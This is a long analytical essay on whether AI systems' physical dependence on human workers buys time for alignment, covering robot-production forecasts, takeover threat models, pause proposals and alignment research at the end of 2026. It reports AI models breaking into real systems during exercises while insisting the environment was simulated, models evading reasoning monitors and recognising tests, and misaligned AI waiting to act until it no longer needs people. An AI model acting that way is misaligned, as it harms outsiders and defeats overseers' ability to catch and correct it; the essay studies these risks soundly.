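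The reply is persuasive about those few dozen leaders, but it gives everyone else little reassurance. It also depends on how much alignment is supposed to achieve. Systems that reliably do what their developers and users intend could still help rival companies and countries push each other toward an outcome none of them wanted. The notes themselves include a version presented as more convincing, with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and customers who prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers.

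Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind describe feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out resistance, which would slow it down. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Expectations about AI could likewise set off major social conflict before the technology arrives. Workers whom AI systems still needed would be well placed to resist. But Jedlička predicts only that the path will be less smooth, and the resisters may not win.

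### An AI that misjudges its needs or does not care

An AI might overestimate its robots, attack too early, and destroy itself along with much of humanity. Or it might not care about its own survival. In AI 2027, individual copies of an earlier model, Agent-4, do not care about being shut down, because researchers shut copies down all the time, but the copies as a group try to survive. If real systems behaved this way, a single copy pursuing some narrow task might ignore a danger that the group would avoid.

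There is now some evidence that AI systems can badly misjudge their surroundings. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

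Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the exercise with stronger clues, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever would let it continue the task, so this may not have been an innocent mistake. If an AI with the same bias wanted to go ahead with a plan, it might persuade itself that it could do without people.

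The incidents also show that an AI can harm outsiders without robots or human accomplices, but the harm was to computer systems and data. Each run involved a single copy working on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no coordination, no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the task. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number but failed to get any, so the case doesn't suggest that AI systems can easily buy what they need. None of the models tried to secure power, chips or workers. The incidents therefore provide almost no evidence about whether an AI could rule people or survive without them.

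The exercises ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models. Better isolation from the internet would have prevented these four incidents, but it would not prevent every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Newer models have improved but are still not reliable. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models.

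The best reply to this last argument is that a reckless AI would probably be bad at taking over the world. Lasting control requires patience, concealment and accurate planning, and an AI that misread its situation would be easier to catch. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably detect behavior like that seen in the incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. But even a failed attack could kill a great many people, and only oversight could prevent the attempt.

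### Protection and bought time

The claim of protection is that people are safe for as long as AI systems need them. The weaker claim of bought time is that a misaligned AI has reason to wait, or lacks the means to take over, for long enough that safety work can make a difference.

| Argument | Claim of protection | Claim of bought time |
|---|---|---|
| An AI rules through people | Fails, because people can lose control while they are still necessary | Fails if the AI can command enough workers before alignment is good enough |
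| An AI seizes control first and builds later | Fails against an AI that can live off existing stocks | Holds, but for less time, unless the AI needs very little hardware |
| People build the robots willingly | Fails, because an AI can gain control during the build-up | Holds, but people may waste the time |
| Tiny machines replace robots | Fails once the machines work | Holds, but for an unknown and perhaps much shorter time |
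| Control passes to AI gradually | Fails, because power can drain away while some human work is still necessary | Holds, but people become less able to use the time |
| An AI misjudges its needs or does not care | Fails, because many people could die | Fails against this kind of AI, which does not wait |

The claim that AI's physical dependence on people protects them fails, but the claim that it gives them more time for safety work holds, with two serious exceptions. The first is that AI systems could rule through people. This is the case in the earlier model of three dates where AI systems can command human labor before alignment is ready, and it becomes more likely as they gain influence over governments. The second is a reckless or indifferent AI, which is more likely to cause a disaster than to establish lasting control.

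The window for safety work is probably shorter than forecasts of full AI self-sufficiency suggest, because an AI might only need to reach the point where the people it still depends on can no longer refuse to help it.

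## How long the dependence will last

Forecasts of self-sufficient AI differ by decades, even between people who use the same definition. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee put the chance that it arrives within 20 years below 10%. His median is 50 years, or about 2076, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never arrives. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and in January 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might come within five.

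People who estimate how long the dependence will last disagree more about robots than about intelligence. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI systems were clever enough to manage without people within ten years, but he doubts that they would have enough usable robots.

### Why it could take decades

Lee's forecast comes largely from reporting on machines that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before his conversation with Cotra, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed to work, and Lee wrote that such robots looked ready to appear everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't name a technical breakthrough that was missing. He suspects that the robots needed more engineering to make them reliable, people still had to maintain them, and the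 profit margins were thin.

Self-driving cars followed a similar course. Lee says that ten years ago, Waymo's robotaxi software handled about 99% of situations correctly, and people tried to predict when it would reach 99.99%, which turned out to be very hard. The cars now drive themselves, but Waymo will need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

A robot that could replace a manual worker would be much harder to build than either. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Hands are a particular problem, because picking up an object without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who interviewed the two, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the touch sensors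 needed to collect data to learn from. She also gave the usual reply, that robots might make up for weak touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars make up for weak cameras with radar and lasers.

Companies may not want a machine that replaces a whole worker. *Seven big advantages human workers have over AI*, an earlier article in Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, describes a robotic arm that scoops food into bowls. People restock the ingredients and install and repair the arm. A humanoid robot could fetch the ingredients, but it would probably break down more often than the arm and create more repair work. Lee suspects that chip factories have already reached this stage. Machines do the routine work there, and the remaining staff know what to do when a particular machine malfunctions. Much of that knowledge has not been written down.

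These points are strongest in combination, because AI will be self-sufficient only once it can do every necessary task without people. A forecast based on average progress in robotics will therefore tend to be too early, even if that progress is fast.

Lee thinks it would take 10–20 years to get from the first robot with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. Subtracting that from his median puts the first such robot around 2056 to 2066, so he expects most of the 50 years to pass before it is built. Very capable AI might shorten that wait, because designing a robot is partly a research problem. Lee concedes that enough smart AI would probably solve this problem, but he thinks it could still need decades.

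Lee's point about durability is weaker than it sounds. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. A robot that wore out after one week would lose money, as Lee says. But one that lasted a year would earn back its price more than eight times, before the cost of power and repairs, so it would not need to last nearly as long as a person's working life. It would still have to do the job as well as a person, and most of today's humanoids can do little useful work.

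### Why it could take ten years or less

Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and AI research at the same time, as AI systems become much more intelligent. She thinks poor control limits robots more than poor hardware does. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful. She expects general-purpose robots to learn many physical jobs together, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and history from one broad body of training data. That would help automate obscure jobs far up the supply chain, which nobody would pay to automate one by one.

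In Planned Obsolescence, she also doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than about two years once AI can do the work. The industry is lightly regulated, people in it like new technology, and an AI company with a slow supplier can try to do the supplier's work itself. Much of the supply chain should also be using earlier AI systems by then, which would make the final upgrade quicker. This argument is more convincing for chip designers than for a quartz mine or an electric utility, where an AI company has less influence and the equipment is older.

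In April 2026, Cotra predicted in Planned Obsolescence that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year, or roughly 2028, 2030 and 2031. She expects AI production to reach these milestones later. Her ten-year forecast for self-sufficiency implies that production will more likely than not be adequate by early 2036, since self-sufficiency requires slightly more than adequate production. Parity and supremacy in production would follow, and she places supremacy well past bare self-sufficiency.

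The research forecasts are already out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated in November that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

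All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human team working without AI, which is close to Cotra's parity in research. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

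Other forecasters expect slightly later dates. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model by assuming that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a research result has real value. This change moves the forecast for AI that beats top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. In a debate with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of such AI before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

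These forecasts are about AI's intelligence, and Lee had already allowed for clever AI by the mid-2030s. Its arrival in 2027 instead should shorten his forecast only if the AI speeds up the design and manufacture of robots. An earlier arrival would also leave less time to build robots beforehand. Millions of useful robots might already be at work by 2036, but very few would be in 2027.

### How fast robots could multiply

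The most optimistic estimates assume that AI can already control robots well. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, divides rapid physical growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which might raise output about tenfold by giving them better instructions, running firms better and moving office workers into manual jobs. Robot factories take over in the second stage, and microscopic machines eventually do so in the third. The tenfold gain would not by itself shorten the window, because people would still be doing the work.

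Forethought estimates that robot factories could double the number of robots in about a year with present physical technology. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. One basis for the estimate is that American manufacturers' buildings and equipment are worth about twice what those manufacturers produce in a year, so reproducing them would take about two years of output. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The other basis is a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night at twice the productivity of an average manual worker. It would earn about $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Including new factories and the added cost of building them quickly raises this to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers lower it to about one.

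Binder gets a similar answer from much better data. His input-output tables record what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. He uses them to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines replaced all the workers and most output went into building more capacity. It would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If only half the output were reinvested, it would double every 20 months. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because he assumes no new technology and production methods designed for robots would probably be faster.

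Neither calculation starts from today's economy, which has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder models the transition from today's economy separately. In that model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. The transition begins only when AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and Binder doesn't claim to know whether that will be in 2030 or 2050.

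Binder also replies to Lee's point about the last 1%. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is a good argument for fast growth, but it doesn't establish self-sufficiency, because the AI systems would need people throughout. If output doubled every year, 20-fold growth would take a little over four years, and if people did only one task in 100, growth could continue for almost seven. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way while the window for safety work was still open. Binder expects the final tasks to be automated by the end of such a period, but nothing in the tables shows that they would be.

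Growth today is much slower. Epoch AI finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, but the rate varies widely by type. In 2025, factories made around 16,000 humanoids, with output doubling every six months, and about 570,000 robotic arms, with output doubling every eight years. Epoch distrusts the humanoid trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

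Gearbox supply limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, and Epoch expects that limit to rise to 1.5–3 million by 2030 on suppliers' existing plans. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Epoch considers production of 1.5–3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible. Much of the delay would come from building factories, which takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Even urgent industrial expansion can take years. The United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry when it entered the Second World War, and needed four years to build one.

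Epoch assumes that people run this expansion and that robots don't help build robots, so its figures don't contradict an annual doubling later. The dispute is about when robots will be good enough to start the faster growth.

### A short, a middle and a long window

These figures give a rough estimate of how long the window will last. It will close when AI can direct robots in every necessary job, factories have made enough robots, and companies have put them to work throughout the supply chain. The estimates are measured from December 2026 and use humanoid robots to represent machines of every kind.

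| | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good enough to run the robots | End of 2027 | February 2029 | Early enough not to matter |
| Robots required | 5 million | 32 million | 100 million |
| Growth in robots | Output reaches 10 million a year by the end of 2030 | Output reaches 3 million a year by early 2032, then the total doubles yearly | Output doubles every three years from 16,000 in 2025 |
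| Extra time for adoption | None | Two years | None |
| Window closes | End of 2030 | Early 2038 | About 2057 |
| Length | 4 years | 11 years | 30 years |

The short window combines the AI Futures Project's faster forecast with the top of Epoch's plausible range. If output stayed near 200,000 a year during 2028 while new factories were built, then rose steadily to 10 million a year, the world would have about 5 million robots by the end of 2030. Cotra thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so 5 million might be enough. But every robot would have to go straight to where it was needed, and robots would have to take over the last task as quickly as the average one. Four years is therefore better read as roughly the shortest plausible window than as a forecast.

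The middle window uses ronbodkin's date for AI and Epoch's more cautious production figures. These give about 2 million robots by early 2032. At Forethought's rate of one doubling a year, there would be 32 million by early 2036, which is comparable to the tens of millions of people that Cotra and Lee think AI depends on today. The window's last two years allow for the longest delay in adoption that Cotra expects.

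The long window assumes that demand does not change dramatically and that the number of humanoids grows only at the average rate for all robots. On those assumptions, there would be 100 million humanoids, Lee's lower figure, in about 2057. His median estimate is almost 20 years later because he also expects it to be a long time before robots are worth making in such numbers.

Errors in the number of robots needed matter less than errors in the growth rate. If ten times as many robots were needed, the middle window would lengthen by just over three years and the long one by ten years. Durability also matters more when growth is slow. If each robot lasted only a year and production rose on the same schedule, the middle window would lengthen by about one year and the long one by about seven.

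The middle estimate is the most believable of the three, though it could easily be wrong by five years or more in either direction. The long estimate is right only if robot production keeps growing at roughly today's average pace for 30 years, even if AI surpasses human experts near the start of that period. Wars have sped up the production of tanks, aircraft and drones for much smaller rewards than a machine that can do most manual work would bring. Erdil's forecast of 2040 is close to the middle estimate but may be for a different event. Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that when powerful AI seems only a few years away, a different definition can easily double or triple the forecast time remaining.

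### What the next three years could settle

The biggest disagreement is over whether robots lack good minds or good bodies. Binder's best evidence that they lack good minds is what machines can do under human control. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines for surgery and underwater construction. Amputees farm and weld with a two-pronged hook that has no sense of touch. These examples show that a crude body under good control can do skilled work, but not that it can do so cheaply or for months without repair.

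A direct test would be to have experienced technicians operate today's robots remotely for several months of ordinary repairs in data centers and chip factories. If the technicians could do nearly every job at a tolerable speed, and the robots kept working, robot bodies would not be the main obstacle. The AI Futures forecast may provide another test. If it is right, AI better than any human expert will have had about two years to practice with robots by the end of 2029. If the robots still cannot replace a pump or rewire a cabinet by then, Lee will have been right about bodies. Erdil's prediction that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027 is a much weaker test, because laundry is light, soft and easy to reach.

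Lee and Cotra also differ over whether the robots must be general-purpose. If robotics advances rapidly but companies buy few humanoids, Lee will conclude that specialized machines still need people beside them. A boom in humanoids, even mediocre ones, would persuade him that he was wrong. Humanoid output in 2029 would be only about 40,000 if it doubled every three years from 2025. If it kept doubling every six months, as it has recently, it would be about 4 million, which is probably more than gearbox suppliers could support. Output of several hundred thousand, sold mainly to factories and mines that then ordered more, would be strong evidence against a median estimate of 50 years.

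Cotra expects specialized machines to do much of the work, so she would also look at jobs. She wants someone to map what people and robots each do at TSMC, in power plants and along the rest of the supply chain, and to update the map as automation spreads. If humanoids stayed rare but the number of people the AI industry needed fell by half in three years, Lee's warning sign would have failed. If robots multiplied and the number of people did not fall, he would be right that automation was making human workers more productive without making them unnecessary.

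The other key question is how much practice an AI needs to learn a physical job. Written records of office work are plentiful, but data on physical work is expensive to collect. If Cotra is right that automated research will produce systems that need far less data, nobody will have to collect examples of every unusual task in mines and factories. Researchers could test this by the end of 2029 on a machine that no robot had worked on before. If a robot could learn to service it with about as much practice as a human apprentice needs, and then do the same with a different machine, Lee's argument from unwritten knowledge would be much weaker. If each new machine still required thousands of demonstrations, people could remain necessary for decades to do the last 1% of jobs.

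## Whether a few years would be enough to solve alignment

The window will probably last about 11 years, though it could be as short as four or as long as several decades. Whether that is long enough depends on how much people need to finish before it closes.

An AI system that behaves well only because it needs human workers, or because guards would catch it misbehaving, may stop behaving well when the window closes. People would need systems they could trust even after those systems could manage without them. A weaker version of this standard applies to AI about as capable as the best human experts. Such systems would meet it if they did honest work, including alignment research, and would keep doing so once they no longer needed anybody. The stronger version requires a method that also works for *superintelligence*, AI far beyond human ability at every intellectual task. Astral Codex Ten's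 *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about Kokotajlo's proposal for slowing AI development, treats this as a higher standard that might take until 2100 to meet.

Meeting the weaker standard during the window would be enough only if nobody built much smarter AI before the trustworthy systems had helped to meet the stronger standard. If companies go from expert-level AI to superintelligence within a year or so, they will need to meet the stronger standard almost at once.

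### A few years with help from AI

The most hopeful view is that AI systems will do most of the alignment research themselves, so a few years could produce as much work as several decades of human effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and points out that such a system could also work on alignment.

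AI already does a good deal of AI research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a way to track its share of the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had taken it over. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from below 1% in February. Leading roughly means doing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous. Because the grades are an AI's opinion, the growth is more informative than the exact percentage.

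OpenAI measured success on individual tasks in a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Without human help, its agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

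These measurements cover AI research in general, and alignment research may not speed up as much. A shortage of chips should hold it back less, because safety work usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. But alignment results are much harder to check. An AI trying to make models more capable can change something, see whether the score improves, and try again. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that alignment has no equally fast and reliable feedback, because a misaligned AI that understood its situation might hide the problem until it no longer needed to.

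People may therefore have to check a lot of the work themselves, and they are already stretched. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work for closer inspection each week, and that about 50 of those reach a person.

Suppose solving alignment would take today's researchers 20 years without AI. If AI can do a share *f* of the work *k* times faster, and the rest goes at the old speed, solving alignment would take 20 × (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*) years.

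| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 years | 10.1 years |
| 90% | 3.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 99% | 2.2 years | 5 months |

The 20-year figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real number. But if people still have to do half of that work at their own pace, even extremely fast AI cannot bring the total below ten years. A few years would be enough only if AI could take over around nine-tenths of the work, including much of the judgment about which results to trust. OpenAI's researchers have not handed that part over to AI, and they still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI also expects research as a whole to speed up less than its measurements suggest.

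AI company leaders disagree about how well alignment work is going. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had made alignment and monitoring reliable enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI同日发布两份文件*. Pachocki wants laboratories to slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants a slower pace but believes that people can build AI safely if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. The complaint seems fair, since fast progress in automating research is evidence that there will be plenty of research labor, but not that this labor can solve alignment in a few years.

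### A decade under a treaty

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland doubts that anybody is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even given the companies' plans to use AI in safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time required, so Lifland concludes that a slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

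*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes Plan A, which it presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it to 2040. Under a deal made in the late 2020s, they ban runaway cycles of AI systems improving AI and inspect each other's data centers to catch cheating. Companies publish how they train their models, and several companies and countries reach similar levels, so that nobody has an overwhelming lead. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the chips that the other has added since the deal began.

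From the early 2030s, the two governments let AI become more capable under a shared ceiling, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as good as the best human experts. The alignment work then goes through four stages, as 80,000 Hours summarizes them:

1. Companies keep AI systems under tight control, with independently trained AIs monitoring one another and teams constantly attacking the defenses.
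2. Researchers use better data, new training methods and tools for looking inside models to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every possible situation.
3. Vast numbers of these AIs do alignment research, possibly thinking much faster than people.
4. They help to develop systems that people can understand far better, or even prove safe.

The second stage comes close to the weaker standard, and the fourth aims for the stronger one. If the fourth stage fails, the pause can continue as long as necessary.

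Kokotajlo is not sure that even ten years would be enough to solve alignment, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if only people did the research. He expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess, and perhaps restart a training run with a different design. Safety measures also take extra time. But if the decade produced a billion honest, human-level AIs that thought 100 times faster than people, he finds it plausible that they could finish solving alignment in a few years.

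So he shares some of the companies' optimism about what trustworthy AI researchers could do. He and the companies disagree mostly about how long it takes to get them, and how anyone would know they were trustworthy. A company that uses its best available model for alignment research in 2028 is either skipping the second stage or hoping to have finished it by then.

The choice of a decade also has as much to do with politics as with research. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to take much longer. Treaties break down. The START agreements on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that had hidden a small share of its chips might secretly build dangerous AI after ten years or more, and better algorithms would gradually make it possible to build dangerous AI with smaller computers. These are good reasons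 to hurry, but they aren't evidence that alignment takes ten years.

Plan A would rely on guarded data centers and the monitoring inside them to keep AI in check, rather than on people's physical importance. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by about 2036, even though governments limit the number of robots. Even if a country gained a decade for alignment research, people would lose much of the leverage they have from doing necessary work before that research was complete.

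The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Overall, he thinks people will not solve these problems in time.

### A halt with no end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, proposes halting progress toward superintelligence until people can build it safely, rather than for a set number of years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which drafts a treaty for such a halt, describes the wait as "potentially decades."

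The draft treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would have stopped models that were already ordinary when the draft appeared. People could keep using existing AI. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, because they would make training below the limit steadily more dangerous.

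Scher and colleagues don't estimate how long alignment will take because they think too little is known. Developers train a model by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more until it performs well. They do not write the model's goals, and nobody can read those goals from the numbers or edit the goals directly. Companies have not managed to reliably solve easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stopping models from cheating on tasks and lying about it. A plan to finish by a certain date would pressure people to declare success when that date arrived.

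In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing down isn't enough if the driver has no idea where the edge is: "You need to stop the car!"

A halt has drawbacks beyond the lost benefits of better AI. The treaty is meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research, so alignment researchers would have to work with roughly the AI that existed when it began. Kokotajlo thinks ten years of mostly human work would probably fail to solve alignment. The halt would then have to last for decades, and Plan A doubts that it could. If it collapsed, a new race could begin with better chips and perhaps better algorithms. The halt would also have to cover nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United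 States would gain only about six months by pausing alone, and that a halt by the United States and China without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

The two camps disagree less about what to do next than their plans suggest, since Lifland also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate either Plan A or a long halt. Which of those is better depends on whether expert-level AI would help with alignment more than it would add to the danger, and on how long governments could keep an agreement. Refusing to name a date is the most honest of the three positions if alignment has to meet the stronger standard. Under the weaker standard, it seems reasonable to plan for ten years with a lot of AI help, while two or three years would be enough only if things went unusually well.

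### Alignment research at the end of 2026

Some of the research that the stronger standard seems to require has become less ambitious. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a model, and Anthropic's team long aimed to explain its models' mechanisms completely. In December, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had turned mainly to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6–18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025).

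Part of the reason is that companies need help now. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". Complete explanations have also been hard to produce. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text are doing better, and Anthropic already uses some in its monitors, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

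These tools are becoming more important because an easier method is becoming less useful. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AIs can read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

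Tests of behavior are also getting harder to trust. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document it published with the model in November, reports more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than elsewhere. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Researchers can now investigate particular failures and catch many of them, which matters a great deal for keeping expert-level AI under control. But some of the sources of evidence that are easiest to gather from are becoming weaker just as AI systems take over more of the research, and nobody has shown that today's methods would work on much smarter systems.

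### Good behavior before and after

All of this evidence comes from AI systems that still need people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the hardest part of alignment is the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to defeat humanity and people can correct it if something goes wrong, and "after", when it could win and a mistake in its aims would be final. Engineers can collect evidence only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

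Physical dependence makes this problem worse, because a misaligned AI that was waiting for the window to close could pass for an aligned one.

Suppose people think a new AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and an aligned AI always passes their tests. If a misaligned AI would pass only 10% of the time, a perfect record lowers the chance that the AI is misaligned from 50% to 9%. If a misaligned AI would pass 95% of the time, because it was waiting until it no longer depended on people, the same record lowers the chance only to 49%. Ten more years of good behavior would add little evidence if the AI had the same reason to behave well throughout. People who find the window reassuring because they expect a misaligned AI to wait should therefore learn very little from an AI's good behavior during it.

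One reply is that today's misaligned models do not wait to misbehave. The Claude models that broke into real companies during exercises made no attempt to hide it, and researchers can study failures like these while the stakes are fairly low. This is a good reason to do as much alignment research as possible early. Studying such failures will help less later if smarter models learn to wait.

Researchers could also run a simulation in which an AI believed that it no longer needed people, and watch what it did. This would only work if the AI took the simulation for reality. In the Claude incidents, a model made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as simulated. The experiment would be unreliable with models that often misjudge whether a situation is real.

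The most promising reply is that people can study motives without relying on behavior. A person who plans to betray an employer next year may do excellent work today, but the plan is in the person's head. If an AI has such a plan, something inside the model must represent it or be ready to produce it, and interpretability tools might find it. Researchers can also train misaligned models under strict security, as Plan A proposes, to learn what misalignment looks like inside a model. And they can study which kinds of training produce which motives, so that their confidence in a model comes partly from knowing how they trained it.

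These methods are currently too unreliable to distinguish an aligned AI from one that is waiting for a chance to act on other aims. If they improved enough to do so, the before-and-after argument would no longer be decisive for expert-level systems. Superintelligence would still be a problem, because researchers would be relying on tools they had tested on weaker systems. An AI might also have no hidden plan to detect, and form new aims only once it had new options. In the last stage of Plan A, researchers would therefore look for designs they can prove things about, instead of better ways to inspect current ones.

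### Why calendar time is a poor measure

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

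Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. The delay holds up one large training run, but the company's other research continues, including the search for better methods. When the run starts in January, the company can presumably use what its researchers have learned since.

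Waiting periods work differently. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new leading model for research on more capable AI until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require 60–90 days. The model gives these median delays for the two policies if they applied throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
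|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

A two-week wait therefore achieves several times as much as a six-week delay to one run, because it applies to every new model and slows how quickly each one can help build the next. The model's estimates are very uncertain, but the difference is large enough that what stops during a pause probably matters more than how long the pause lasts.

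A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If they stay in safety, the benefit to alignment could be much larger than you would expect from a delay of 2–3 days.

If AI can do most experts' jobs by 2029 and becomes self-sufficient in 2038, the nine years in between could contain far more alignment work than people have done so far. But companies could instead spend the first of those years building superintelligence, and a shortage of robots would not prevent that. AI would still depend on people physically, but alignment methods would have to meet the stronger standard from then on.

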